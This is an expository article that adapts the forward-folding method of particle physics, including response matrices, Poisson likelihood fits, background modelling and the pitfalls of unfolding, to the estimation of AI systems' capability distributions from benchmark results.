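# Forward-folding for AI benchmarks: estimating capability distributions from coarse and incomplete test results

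## What a detector and a benchmark each fail to record

Forward-folding is a method from particle physics for comparing a theory with data from an imperfect instrument, such as a particle detector. Physicists calculate what the instrument would record if the theory were true, then compare that with what it did record. (Unfolding instead starts from the record and tries to undo the instrument's distortions.) Forward-folding can be applied by analogy to AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. A benchmark also gives a distorted and incomplete record of what people want to measure, and its distortions are similar enough to a detector's for much of the same arithmetic to apply.

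### Lost, blurred and unwanted particles

Physicists measure a particle's energy with a calorimeter, a detector that stops the particle and registers the energy it loses. CERN's guide *How a detector works* describes the usual design as layers of a dense absorber, such as lead, alternating with an active material, such as plastic scintillator or liquid argon. Software then converts the detector's signals into an energy, a step physicists call reconstruction. Each particle therefore has a true energy and, if detection and reconstruction succeed, a recorded one.

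Some particles have no recorded energy. Muons and neutrinos pass through a calorimeter without stopping, and any detector has a threshold below which it misses particles. The probability that a particle of a given true energy leaves a record is the detector's *efficiency* at that energy. *An Unfolding Method for High Energy Physics Experiments* (Blobel) calls this probability the acceptance, though many physicists use that word only for losses due to the detector's layout, such as particles that travel where there is no detector. Efficiency usually depends on more than the plotted quantity. *A response-matrix-centred approach to presenting cross-section measurements* (Koch, 2019) gives the example of two theories that predict different fractions of particles below the threshold. The same detector then has a different average efficiency under each theory, so a single efficiency figure depends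 on a guess about the incoming particles.

For the particles that do leave a record, the recorded energy scatters around the true one. *Resolution* is how finely the record separates different true energies. The CMS electromagnetic calorimeter group (2025), in *Performance of the front-end electronics of the CMS electromagnetic calorimeter barrel*, measured the scatter for one of CERN's large detectors by firing electrons of known energy at a small array of crystals. The group modelled the relative spread as

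σ(E)/E = N/E ⊕ S/√E ⊕ C,

where ⊕ means squaring the terms, adding them and taking the square root. N stands for electronic noise and S for chance fluctuations in the shower of particles that the electron sets off. C collects effects that do not shrink with energy, such as leakage out of the back of the crystals. In the 2018 tests S came to 0.029 (in units of √GeV, a GeV being a billion electronvolts) and C to 0.37%. For an electron of 100 GeV, leaving noise out, that gives a spread of about half a GeV.

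A detector with poor resolution records many particles in the wrong bin of the histogram, which BenZvi's *Instrument Response and Unfolding* calls smearing. A detector can also respond non-linearly, which makes its readings systematically off, but Blobel singles out smearing as the really difficult effect to correct.

*Background* is the opposite of loss, and consists of unwanted entries in the record. In BenZvi's example, gamma-ray experiments typically reject 99.9% of cosmic rays during selection. But cosmic rays outnumber gamma rays a thousand to one, so half of the remaining events are still background.

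Koch (2023), in *Forward Folding*, sums up the three effects as lost events, added events and events with altered properties. Gasperini, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization-based Unfolding in High-Energy Physics*, simulated a detector that loses and alters events. It kept each event with probability 0.8 and added to its value a random number with mean −0.08 and standard deviation 0.17. Out of 10,000 true events, such a detector records about 8,000, with values that are slightly too low on average and some events in the wrong bins. Physicists tabulate efficiency and blur for each bin in a response matrix, then add the expected background.

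### What a benchmark records

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardized suite of datasets, tasks and success measures, all fixed beforehand. The benchmark tests a *system*, which is a model together with its prompt, tools and computing budget. The system attempts each task once or several times, a grader decides whether each attempt succeeded, and the evaluator reports the average.

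*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) is a typical case. The benchmark has 1,078 middle-school and 1,150 high-school questions. Nine language models answered every question three times, and all nine received the same prompt at each school level. Another language model graded the answers, marking recall questions right or wrong and scoring the rest 0, 0.5 or 1. Empty answers, errors and refusals scored 0.

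Each of the detector's faults has a counterpart in benchmarks. A recall question gives one bit per attempt, so a model with a 90% chance of answering correctly and a model with a 20% chance can get the same result. Errors are a kind of inefficiency, but a calorimeter records nothing when it misses a particle, while a benchmark scores an error as zero, like a wrong answer (Schroeder and colleagues do report a separate rate for such responses). Background consists of passes that do not come from the ability in question, such as lucky guesses and remembered answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that many models may have trained on data from the benchmarks that test them.

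A benchmark also records nothing about the tasks it leaves out. *Coverage* is the part of the target task population that a benchmark samples. Since no one can test a system on every possible input, *The Role of Rigor* describes the benchmark as a sufficiently representative set of examples. Whether a given set is representative depends on choices that can seem routine. Schroeder and colleagues, for instance, dropped 45 middle-school and 44 high-school questions on which their three judge models disagreed. This is sensible quality control, but the tested models might also have differed on those questions, and the scores can't show whether they did.

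### What the average hides

A system's *success rate* on task x, written p(x), is the probability that it solves x in one attempt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) starts from this quantity, for a fixed system and grader. The system's *capability distribution* is the distribution of p(x) over tasks drawn at random from a stated population. We write it as G(u), the probability that a randomly drawn task has p(x) ≤ u.

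Their example has two tasks. One comes up 75% of the time and the system solves it with probability 0.2; the other comes up 25% of the time and the system solves it with probability 0.8. The capability distribution puts weight 0.75 on 0.2 and weight 0.25 on 0.8, and its mean, 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, is the expected benchmark score. The distribution describes how success rates differ between tasks, not how certain anyone is of the rate on a single task. It changes if either the system or the mix of tasks changes. Milletarì and Kundu compare the averaging to coarse-graining in physics, such as describing a fluid only in bulk, which is useful but loses the detail about its molecules.

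Two invented systems show how much detail a benchmark score can omit. System A solves half the tasks every time and the other half never, while system B solves every task half the time. Both score 50%. With five attempts per task, A solves 50% of the tasks at least once and B solves 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97% (evaluators call this figure pass@5). If all five attempts must succeed, A still scores 50% but B drops to 3%. Someone who can easily check answers and try again would want B, while someone who lets the system issue refunds unsupervised would want A and would limit it to the tasks it can do.

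The variance of a single pass-or-fail result can be split in the same way. If the mean success rate is m, the variance is m(1 − m), which equals the within-task variance p(1 − p) averaged across tasks, plus the variance of p between tasks. The total is 0.25 for both A and B, but it comes entirely from variation between tasks in A and within tasks in B.

Real systems are less extreme, but the effect is still large. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software calls, a panel of models attempted each of 467 tasks five times. The share of tasks a model solved at least once ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%, but the share it solved all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. Chance alone would have produced a spread of about seven points in the second share. The models differed mostly in how consistently they solved tasks that nearly all of them could solve. In a smaller example from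 *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), only 12 of the 24 tasks passed at least once in repeated runs were passed every time.

The same contrast appears between sets of tasks. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to results from 22 language models. NIST's summary, *New Report*, highlights two task sets on which models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question and varied more from question to question, which is closer to system A. When they judged whether logical arguments were valid, more of the variation was within individual questions, which is closer to system B.

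The ranking of two models can depend on how many attempts must succeed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, looked at 118 pairs of models whose average success differed by at most two points. In 53% of the pairs, one model ranked higher if one success in five was enough, and the other ranked higher if all five attempts had to succeed. Their five attempts used five rewordings of the same question, whereas most such studies repeat one wording. In 11 of 12 settings in a controlled comparison, answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to one wording. A success rate is therefore not well defined until it is specified what may change between attempts. If the system is defined to include its prompt, the wording stays fixed.

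The capability distribution is itself a summary that omits which tasks have which success rate. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on office software for managing customers, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each passed 451 of 555 tasks. Of the 104 tasks each system failed, only 34 were common to all three. Three systems could have identical capability distributions and still fail on different tasks.

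### Three meanings of "true capability"

Researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). People who separate the two can mean at least three different things by the distinction.

One is the set of success rates over a population of tasks, as above. That population can be either the questions in the test or the wider universe of similar questions. Keller and colleagues call performance on the first benchmark accuracy and performance on the second generalized accuracy. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts per task can make the estimate of the benchmark's own average arbitrarily precise, but do not remove the uncertainty about unseen tasks. More attempts also do not correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

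Another is a latent ability score, a number that supposedly lies behind the answers and that statisticians infer by comparing many systems on many tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses such scores to put models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale, but acknowledges that it is unclear exactly what a capability score of 3 means. That may not matter for many uses, such as ranking. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) objects more broadly that benchmarks differ from rulers and scales because they measure abstract constructs for which no definite metric exists. This objection seems to apply more to ability scores than to success rates, because anyone could check a success rate on a given task, with a given grader, by running more attempts, while an ability score depends on a model of how ability produces answers. That dependence is one reason *Position* (2025) calls for evaluators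 to state their theory of capability openly.

The remaining meaning is what a model could do with the best prompting and tools anyone might find. *A Rosetta Stone* notes that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the amount of computation and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. A failure may therefore show only that the model failed with one particular setup. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform a particular dangerous task.

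Forward-folding of benchmark results is mainly a way to estimate success rates over a stated population of tasks. It can also estimate ability scores when many systems have attempted the same tasks. It can give at most a lower bound on a system's best possible performance, because the data come from the particular prompts and tools that testers used.

### Matching the two instruments

| In a particle detector | In an AI benchmark |
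| --- | --- |
| Event: one particle arrives | One attempt at one task |
| True energy | Success rate of the system on that task |
| Reconstruction: signals become an energy | Grading: an answer becomes a pass or a fail |
| Efficiency | Share of attempts that yield something to grade |
| Resolution | How finely the passes separate different success rates |
| Acceptance, in the sense of layout | Task selection, which sets the coverage |
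| Background | Passes from guesses, leaked answers or grader mistakes |

Success rate corresponds only loosely to particle energy. All attempts at a task share one success rate, so an evaluator can reduce the blur by running the same task twenty times. This is not possible with a particle, which has its own energy and cannot be measured again once it has stopped in the calorimeter. Much of the blur in benchmark results also has a different origin, since it comes from chance in the system's own behaviour and would remain even with a perfect grader.

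The analogy fails most seriously over calibration. Physicists can aim particles of known energy at a detector and see what it records. *Study of energy response and resolution of the ATLAS Tile Calorimeter* (Abdallah, Angelidakis and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test with beams of 16, 18, 20 and 30 GeV. Benchmark researchers have no AI systems of independently known capability to test in the same way.

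## How physicists fit a model through a detector's response

Physicists use test beams, like the ones at CERN, to measure how a detector responds to a few kinds of particle at a few energies. Experiments record a much wider mix, so physicists work out the rest of the response by simulation. They generate particles with known properties and track each one through a computer model of the detector. Koch described the full procedure in 2019 for neutrino experiments, but it works for any experiment that counts events.

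### Building the response matrix

Physicists sort the simulated events twice. Each event goes into one true bin, according to the properties it started with, and into at most one recorded bin, according to what the simulated detector registered. An event that the detector missed has a true bin but no recorded bin. Each entry of the response matrix is then a simple fraction,

Rᵢⱼ = Nᵢⱼ / Nⱼ,

where Nⱼ is the number of simulated events in true bin j, missed ones included, and Nᵢⱼ is the number of those that ended up in recorded bin i.

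A simple detector might sort particles only into low and high energy. Of 10,000 simulated low-energy particles, 6,000 land in the low recorded bin, 2,000 land in the high one and 2,000 leave no record. The first column of R is then (0.6, 0.2), and its sum, 0.8, is the efficiency for low-energy particles. If the column for high-energy particles is (0.2, 0.5), their efficiency is 0.7. R therefore accounts for both the particles the detector misses and those it puts in the wrong bin.

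To fold a theory through the detector, physicists multiply its expected true counts μ by this table:

ν = Rμ, or, bin by bin, νᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ μⱼ.

A theory that predicts 100 low-energy and 50 high-energy particles has μ = (100, 50). The low recorded bin should then hold 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 70 particles, and the high one 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 45.

In practice, bins often combine several quantities. *Spectrum and extension of the inverse-Compton emission of the Crab Nebula* (2024), for instance, describes a fit to gamma rays sorted by energy and two sky coordinates, with a response that blurs both energy and direction. The arithmetic is the same as for a single quantity, because physicists can number the bins and treat them as one list.

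Building R takes a great deal of simulation, but only once. Testing each new theory then takes one multiplication instead of another run of the full detector simulation. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, that simulation covers about 100 million electronic channels, according to *The Linear Template Fit* (Britzger, 2021). Koch therefore wants experiments to publish R alongside their raw counts, which would let theorists outside the collaboration test new ideas against old data without access to the experiment's software.

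### Fitting the recorded counts

Suppose the detector in the example records 81 low-energy and 36 high-energy particles, where the theory predicts 70 and 45. Koch treats these counts as exact, although physicists usually draw error bars on them. If an experiment records 16 events, for example, there is no uncertainty about that number. The uncertainty of ±4 applies only when someone uses the 16 to estimate the average count over many repeats of the experiment.

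The randomness therefore belongs to the prediction. If a bin's expected count is ν and the events arrive independently, the probability of recording exactly n follows the Poisson distribution, νⁿe^(−ν)/n!. Multiplying these probabilities over all bins gives the *likelihood*, the probability of the whole set of recorded counts if the theory is true:

L(μ) = Πᵢ νᵢ^(nᵢ) e^(−νᵢ) / nᵢ!, with ν = Rμ.

In the example, the two factors are about 0.0195 and 0.0252, and the likelihood is about 0.0005. Any exact pair of counts is improbable, so a likelihood is meaningful only when compared with other likelihoods.

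Most theories have adjustable parameters. To fit them, a computer tries many values, folds the prediction for each one through R and keeps the values with the highest likelihood. Suppose the theory fixes the two-to-one ratio of low-energy to high-energy particles but not the total. The best total is then about 153 true particles instead of 150, because that makes the predicted number of recorded particles equal to the 117 in the data. The predicted counts become 71.2 and 45.8.

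A common shortcut is to minimise the sum of squared differences between counts and predictions, each divided by an estimated variance. According to *Chi-square and Poissonian Data* (2008), this can shift the best-fit parameters by their statistical error or more, even when the counts are fairly high. For example, using the recorded count as the variance gives too much weight to bins that happened to come out low. Maximising the Poisson likelihood instead avoids this problem.

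Theoretical predictions can also be slow to compute. Britzger mentions particle-physics predictions that would take from several hundred to a few thousand years on a single processor core, so a fit can't recompute them at every step. Physicists instead calculate predictions in advance for a few parameter values and interpolate between these predictions, which are called *templates*.

### Allowing for an uncertain detector

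The table R is uncertain because the simulated detector never matches the real one perfectly. Physicists may know the real detector's momentum resolution, for example, only to within a few percent. Koch accounts for this by making many versions of the simulation, each with detector properties drawn at random from their plausible ranges in proportion to their probability. Running the full simulation hundreds of times would usually take too much computing time, so physicists reweight or adjust the events of one baseline run. Each version yields its own "toy" matrix, and the likelihood of a theory is the average of its likelihoods under all the toys. Extreme detectors are rare among the toys, so they affect the average little.

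Allowing for uncertainty about the detector can make data fit a theory much better. In the example, suppose a second, equally plausible matrix has (0.65, 0.15) as its first column instead of (0.6, 0.2), so that slightly fewer low-energy particles are recorded in the high bin. The same theory now predicts counts of 75 and 40, and the likelihood of the data rises from 0.0005 to 0.0019. The average likelihood over the two matrices is 0.0012, more than twice the original figure.

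Physicists can also take the toy matrix with the highest likelihood instead of the average. Koch warns that the answer can then depend on how many toys they generate. If a detector property has no firm limits, a larger set of toys will contain more extreme ones, and the best fit may keep improving as the set grows.

The limited number of simulated events also adds uncertainty. Koch estimates the efficiency of each true bin as if the simulation had contained two extra events, one recorded and one missed. If a bin has ten simulated events and the detector recorded all ten, the estimate is 11/12 rather than 1. Further toy matrices can be drawn from the spread around this estimate. As a rough guideline, Koch recommends an average of more than 50 simulated events per true bin, so that the two extra events have little effect on the estimates.

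### Giving background its own bins

Koch rules out subtracting the background from the data before fitting, even when the background is known perfectly, because the remaining numbers no longer follow a Poisson distribution. For example, a recorded bin might have an expected 30 signal events and 40 background events. Its total varies from one experiment to the next with a standard deviation of √70, or about 8.4. Subtracting 40 lowers the average to 30 but leaves the standard deviation at 8.4, whereas a Poisson count with an average of 30 has a standard deviation of only about 5.5. A fit that treated the remainder as a Poisson count would greatly understate the uncertainty. In a bin with few events, the remainder can even be negative, which is impossible for a count.

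The remedy is to leave the data unchanged and add the background to the prediction. In the simplest form, the prediction is ν = Rμ + b, where b is the expected background in each recorded bin. *Backwards Gamma-Ray Bursts* (2025), a search for exploding black holes in the records of two space telescopes, uses a formula of this kind.

Koch goes further and gives background processes their own true bins and columns in R. If the example had 40 background events, each with a 10% chance of landing in the low recorded bin and a 5% chance of landing in the high one, R would gain a third column, (0.1, 0.05), and the prediction would rise from (70, 45) to (74, 47). The number 40 is now part of the theory, so physicists can revise it later or let the fit adjust it. They can also add recorded bins in which background dominates, known as control regions, to help estimate the number of background events.

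A background that comes mainly from the quirks of one detector doesn't need such detailed treatment. Koch suggests storing its recorded shape as a single column and leaving only its strength adjustable. Other backgrounds produce exactly the same signals as the process under study. They have to share the signal's true bins, and only the theory can predict the amount of each.

### Keeping the theory out of the matrix

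This method assumes that R depends only on the detector. But each entry of R is an average over all the simulated events in a true bin, so, like a single efficiency figure, it can also depend on the mix of events predicted by the theory used in the simulation. If it does, a test of another theory with the same R would use the wrong detector response.

Koch's mock experiment shows how a response matrix can depend on the theory being tested. Its events have two properties, x and y. The detector blurs x, and its chance of recording an event, called the efficiency, depends only on y, rising from near zero when y is very low to 90% when y is very high. A physicist who cares only about x might use true bins in x alone. In theory A, x and y are unrelated, and the average efficiency is about 50% at every x. In theory B, high x tends to go with high y, so the average efficiency is about 58% at x =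 1 and 32% at x = −1. A matrix with bins only in x would therefore differ between the theories, even though the detector is the same. With true bins in both x and y, the difference largely disappears, because the efficiency is nearly constant within a narrow range of y.

So the true bins have to cover every property that noticeably affects detection, even those nobody wants to measure. The recorded bins can stay coarse. *Forward Folding Issues and Ideas* (Koch, 2018) gives an example from T2K, a neutrino experiment in Japan, with 16 recorded bins and 11,760 true bins. No one could invert the matrix relating them to recover the true counts, but folding doesn't require that.

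Koch recommends binning by properties close to what the detector senses directly, such as the momentum of a muon, whose track bends in a magnetic field. The energy of the incoming neutrino is a poor choice because the detector can't see the neutrino. Physicists have to infer its energy from the particles it knocks out of a nucleus, and that inference depends on the nuclear theory that the experiment may be meant to test.

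Each added property multiplies the number of bins, and the simulation has to fill them all. In the T2K example, only 5,353 of the 11,760 true bins contained any simulated events. Physicists don't know how the detector would respond to events in the empty bins, so they cannot test a theory that predicts events there. Koch also warns against testing a theory that predicts more events in a bin than the simulation produced. In practice, physicists use only the few properties that affect detection most, and merge neighbouring bins where the detector's response barely changes.

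To check whether the bins are good enough, physicists build R twice, from simulations based on different theories, and compare the results. The two matrices will never agree exactly, because each rests on a finite number of random events. Koch therefore measures the gap between them with the *Mahalanobis distance* D, a distance in units of the scatter expected from chance:

D² = dᵀ S⁻¹ d,

where d lists the average differences between corresponding entries and S is the covariance matrix of those differences, which describes how much they vary by chance and how far they vary together. If the differences follow a normal distribution, D² has a known distribution too, and physicists can look up how often chance alone would produce a larger value. In the mock experiment, D² came out too large for chance when the bins failed to cover the difference between the theories, and within the expected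 range or below it when they did. Koch sets no fixed threshold but leans towards strictness, since changing the bins is fairly cheap.

A matrix must pass this test, but passing is not enough, because the available theories may resemble one another in the respect that matters. Their matrices will then agree and still be wrong for a theory that nobody has thought of. Koch suggests simulating particles with arbitrary distributions that follow no theory, or at least reweighting the existing events in arbitrary ways, though reweighting cannot create kinds of events that the simulation never produced. Koch concedes that no test can prove a matrix independent of theory, and that the analyst eventually has to judge when the remaining dependence is small enough. An evaluator who measures a benchmark's response on some AI systems and applies it to others makes the same kind of judgement.

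### Judging the fit

The best-fitting version of a theory may still fit badly. To find out, physicists compare its likelihood with the highest that any prediction could reach, which is the likelihood of a prediction that matches every recorded count exactly. Cousins, May and Sun (2016), in *Should unfolded histograms be used to test hypotheses?*, use this comparison as their reference test. Taking twice the difference between the logarithms of the two likelihoods gives the goodness-of-fit statistic

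2 Σᵢ [νᵢ − nᵢ + nᵢ ln(nᵢ/νᵢ)].

The Poisson deviance is zero when the observed counts match the prediction exactly, and it grows as they move away from it. An empty bin contributes twice its predicted count, 2νᵢ. Astronomers call this number the Cash or C statistic, according to *Maximum-likelihood regression with systematic errors for astronomy and the physical sciences* (2024).

For counts of (81, 36) against a prediction of (70, 45), the low bin contributes 1.64 and the high bin 1.93, for a total of about 3.6. Whether that is large depends on the values chance would produce if the theory and R were both right. When the expected counts are large, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus the number of fitted parameters. Here the theory fixed both predictions beforehand, so no parameters were fitted and there are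 two degrees of freedom. The p-value, the probability of a total of 3.6 or more, is then about 0.17. A mismatch at least this large would occur in roughly one experiment in six even if the theory were true, so this result is no reason to reject it.

The number of fitted parameters can change the conclusion. When the theory's total is left free, the statistic barely improves, from 3.58 to 3.54, because the mismatch is in the ratio of the two bins, not their sum. But fitting the total uses one degree of freedom, so the p-value drops to about 0.06.

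Cousins, May and Sun checked the chi-square approximation on simulated experiments, each with ten bins and about 1,000 events. The statistic followed the approximation as expected, but an older alternative, which divides each squared difference by the recorded count, departed from it noticeably.

With fewer events the approximation fails. *Distribution of the C statistic with applications to the sample mean* (2019) reports significant deviations below about ten expected counts per bin. According to *A comparison of methods for Poisson regression in the presence of background* (2026), the average contribution per bin is somewhat above the chi-square value of one when a bin expects a few counts, and can be well below it when the bin expects less than one. At an expected count of 0.1, a direct calculation gives an average of 0.47 per bin, so a true theory would score about 47, give or take 9,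 across a hundred such bins. A score of 80 would then be strong evidence against the theory, but it would look better than average if compared with a chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom.

Physicists avoid this problem by simulating the experiment many times. They take the best-fitting prediction, draw random Poisson counts for every bin, refit the theory to those artificial counts and compute the statistic again. The p-value is the share of artificial experiments that fit at least as badly as the real one. The same approach helps when the detector's response is uncertain. That uncertainty adds variation to the recorded counts beyond Poisson chance. The chi-square approximation ignores this extra variation, but simulations can include it by using a different toy matrix for each artificial experiment.

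Koch's own tests of fit use simulated p-values, which can take a lot of computation. One p-value needs on the order of a hundred artificial experiments, and a fully rigorous test would repeat this for at least 10,000 settings of the theory's parameters, with a refit each time. Koch instead simulates only from the best-fitting setting, an approximation that needs checking. *Six Maxims of Statistical Acumen for Astronomical Data Analysis* (2024) uses a ten-bin example to compare this kind of simulation with a conditional test, which uses only artificial data sets that lead to the same fitted parameters as the real one. At a strict threshold, the conditional test can be over 30% more likely to reject a false theory.

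A low p-value from any method shows that the theory and the response matrix together fail to match the data, but not which of the two is wrong.

### Measuring gamma-ray bursts

The MAGIC telescopes on La Palma detect gamma rays by the faint flashes of light they set off in the atmosphere. Their targets include gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, extremely bright events in distant galaxies. The number of gamma rays from a burst usually falls with energy as a power law, and the exponent, or slope, helps physicists infer how the burst produced them. At high energies, the number that reaches Earth should fall much more sharply, because infrared and visible light between the galaxies absorbs the most energetic gamma rays.

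Mizobuchi, Aliu and colleagues (2005), in *Reconstruction methods of energy spectra for high redshift sources with the MAGIC Telescope*, worked out how well forward-folding could measure both features. They described the spectrum as

dN/dE = F × (E/10 GeV)^α × exp(−E/E_cut),

with slope α and cutoff energy E_cut. The telescope doesn't record energy directly. It records the total amount of light in the camera, so the response matrix ran from true energy to amount of light. The efficiency came in as an effective collecting area that changes with energy. The team multiplied a trial spectrum by the area and the matrix, compared the result with the data, changed the slope and cutoff, and repeated this until the two agreed.

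The bursts in that study were simulated, with 1,000 artificial data sets for each combination of slope and cutoff. For a burst observed for 300 seconds with a slope of −2.2 and a cutoff at 100 GeV, the fit recovered the slope to within about 0.1 and the cutoff to within about 14%. The precision depended heavily on the spectrum. For a fainter source, an active galaxy observed for ten hours, the upper error on a 100 GeV cutoff was 17 GeV with a slope of −2.2 but 84 GeV with a slope of −2.6, which leaves far fewer gamma rays near the cutoff.

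In January 2019, the MAGIC telescopes began recording a real gamma-ray burst about a minute after it started. *Teraelectronvolt emission from the γ-ray burst GRB 190114C* (Acciari, Ansoldi and colleagues, 2020) describes the fit. The team simulated gamma rays to match that night's moonlight and the telescopes' low angle above the horizon. They assumed a plain power law at the source, reduced it with a published model of the absorption, and folded the result through the telescopes' response. The best-fit slope was −2.22, with a statistical error of about 0.25 and an instrumental error of about the same size. They estimated the instrumental error by repeating the analysis with the light scale raised and lowered by 15%, which is a small-scale version of using toy matrices.

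The team found no cutoff in the spectrum at the source. They repeated the fit with different limits on the maximum energy and concluded with 95% confidence that the spectrum extended beyond 1 TeV (1,000 GeV). At the top of the energy range, absorption removes all but about one in 300 gamma rays, so few arrived. To set an upper limit for the first energy bin without a clear signal, the team therefore checked the textbook statistics against 10,000 simulated experiments and used the simulated distribution instead.

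LHAASO, an array of particle detectors in the mountains of Sichuan, did measure a cutoff, in an exceptionally bright burst in October 2022. The LHAASO Collaboration (2023), in *Very high energy gamma-ray emission beyond 10 TeV from GRB 221009A*, folded two spectral shapes through the detectors' response. One was a power law with an exponential cutoff, and the other was a curve that steepens gradually. For the later part of the burst, the curve fitted badly (p = 0.00005). The power law with a cutoff was a borderline fit (p = 0.05) and put the cutoff at about 2 TeV. This does not conflict with the MAGIC result, because LHAASO fitted the spectrum as it arrived at Earth, after absorption. When the collaboration included absorption in the prediction, a plain power law fitted well.

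The LHAASO fit departed from Koch's recipe by subtracting the estimated background and minimising squared differences, using error bars for the subtracted counts instead of a Poisson likelihood. The subtraction was fairly small, because the background was only about 17 of the 142 events.

The collaboration also estimated the energies of individual gamma rays, but the estimates depended on the assumed shape of the spectrum. The array's energy resolution is only about 40%, so a gamma ray recorded at a high energy may well be a less energetic one whose energy the array overestimated. How likely this is depends on how many less energetic gamma rays there were. For the most energetic event, the collaboration estimated 17.8 TeV if the spectrum followed the gradual curve and 12.2 TeV if it had the cutoff.

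## Why physicists fold the prediction instead of correcting the data

Physicists who know the response matrix R could also use it to correct the data. The recorded counts are roughly Rμ, so multiplying them by the inverse, R⁻¹, should recover the true counts μ. This is the simplest form of unfolding. It would be exact if every bin held its expected count, but real counts vary by chance, and inversion can magnify that variation until it hides the true counts.

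### How inversion magnifies errors

Suppose a detector blurs more than the one in the last section, so that the columns of R are (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5). A low-energy particle is then only slightly more likely to land in the low recorded bin than in the high one. If the true expected counts are μ = (100, 50), the detector should record ν = (70, 65) on average. The standard deviation is about eight in each bin, so an ordinary run might record (78, 57). Inverting those counts gives an estimate for μ of (180, −30), in which the low-energy count is nearly twice its true value and the high-energy count is negative, which is impossible.

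Inversion went wrong here because the detector preserves 90% of the sum of the two bins but only 10% of their difference. A true difference of 50 particles shrinks to an expected difference of 5 in the record, where chance variation has a standard deviation of about 11.6. Inversion multiplies the recorded difference by ten to undo the blurring, which also multiplies the chance variation by ten, so the unfolded difference has a standard deviation of about 116. The experiment would need about 22 times as much data to bring that down to half the true difference. Inversion estimates the sum much more accurately, and in this example gets it exactly right, at 150.

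Unfolding amplifies chance errors less when the detector is sharper. With the matrix from the last section, the same chance errors of +8 and −8 would have moved the two unfolded counts by about 22 and 25 instead of 80 each.

Kuusela (2025), in *Introduction to Unfolding Methods in High Energy Physics*, calls unfolding an ill-posed problem because very different true histograms can lead to almost the same recorded one. More bins usually make this worse. Blurring barely changes a histogram's broad shape but nearly erases fine patterns, such as counts that alternate up and down from bin to bin. Inversion then has to multiply what remains of them by a huge factor. In Kuusela's demonstration, the histograms peak near 500, but inverting the recorded one gives swings of order 10¹³.

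The *condition number* of a matrix measures this danger. It is the factor by which the matrix scales the pattern it preserves best, divided by the factor for the pattern it preserves worst. For the two-bin detector it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. In a 40-bin simulation of particle jets that Kuusela describes, it is about 10¹⁷.

Collecting more data helps only slowly. In *Unfolding is not unsmearing*, Schmelling (2024) simulated a low-resolution detector that recorded 20 million events, and inversion still gave swings far larger than the number of events. Schmelling split the true histogram into independent patterns, like the sum and the difference above, and counted how many events go towards measuring each. Nearly all of them go towards the first few patterns, so the others are barely measured, yet they contribute most of the variance in the unfolded result.

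*Unfolding by Folding* (Vischia, 2020) estimates the true histogram without inverting a matrix. It generates many candidate histograms, folds each one and keeps the candidate whose folded version is closest to the data. The method can run even with more true bins than recorded ones. Even without the inverse, it needs extra assumptions when the blurring is severe, because the data no longer contain all the information needed to recover the true histogram.

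Folding a prediction avoids these problems. *How to Use Experimental Data to Compute the Probability of Your Theory* (Choudalakis, 2011) points out that a theory's expected counts have no chance fluctuations, so the matrix has no noise to magnify. The data also stay unchanged, with each bin an independent count. In the two-bin example, the record (78, 57) fits both the true theory (100, 50), with a p-value of 0.38, and a theory of (75, 75), with a p-value of 0.19. Folding doesn't recover the lost information either, but it leads to the sensible conclusion that this experiment can't tell the two theories apart.

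### Regularization and its cost

Physicists who do unfold almost always add an assumption about the true histogram's shape, usually that it is fairly smooth. This is called *regularization*, and it adds some bias to the estimate but greatly reduces its random variation.

One common way to do it is to work towards the answer in steps and stop early. The iterative method starts from a guess μ, folds it to get ν = Rμ, compares ν with the recorded counts n, and updates each true bin by

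new μⱼ = (μⱼ / εⱼ) Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ nᵢ / νᵢ,

where εⱼ is the efficiency of true bin j. If a recorded bin holds more events than the guess predicts, the formula raises the true bins that feed it most. Particle physicists often call this Iterative Bayesian Unfolding, a name Kuusela considers a misnomer, since the method simply climbs towards the maximum of the ordinary likelihood. Astronomers know it as Lucy–Richardson deconvolution.

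For the record (78, 57), a first guess of (75, 75) becomes about (80, 70) after four steps. If the method ran forever, it would reach (150, 0), which is the best fit without negative counts. Stopping early avoids that extreme but leaves the answer close to the starting guess. With the same data, four steps from a guess of (100, 50) give about (103, 47).

In larger problems, the estimate typically improves for a while and then gets worse as the method starts fitting chance fluctuations in the data. In one of Kuusela's simulations, the estimate after 100 steps fits on a plot that goes up to 500, but after 100,000 steps it needs one that goes up to 1,500.

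Other methods put the preference for smoothness into the fit itself. They maximise

log L(μ) − δP(μ),

where P is a penalty that is large for implausible histograms, typically those with a lot of curvature, and δ sets how much the penalty counts. Still others drop the poorly measured patterns altogether. Schmelling describes the result of that as a biased version of the truth, with a response matrix of its own. The unfolding has replaced the detector's blurring with a different, milder one.

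Whether a curve is smooth can also depend on the variable used. Zech (2016) notes in *Analysis of distorted measurements* that unfolding a distribution of masses will therefore usually give a result incompatible with the one from unfolding the same data as squared masses.

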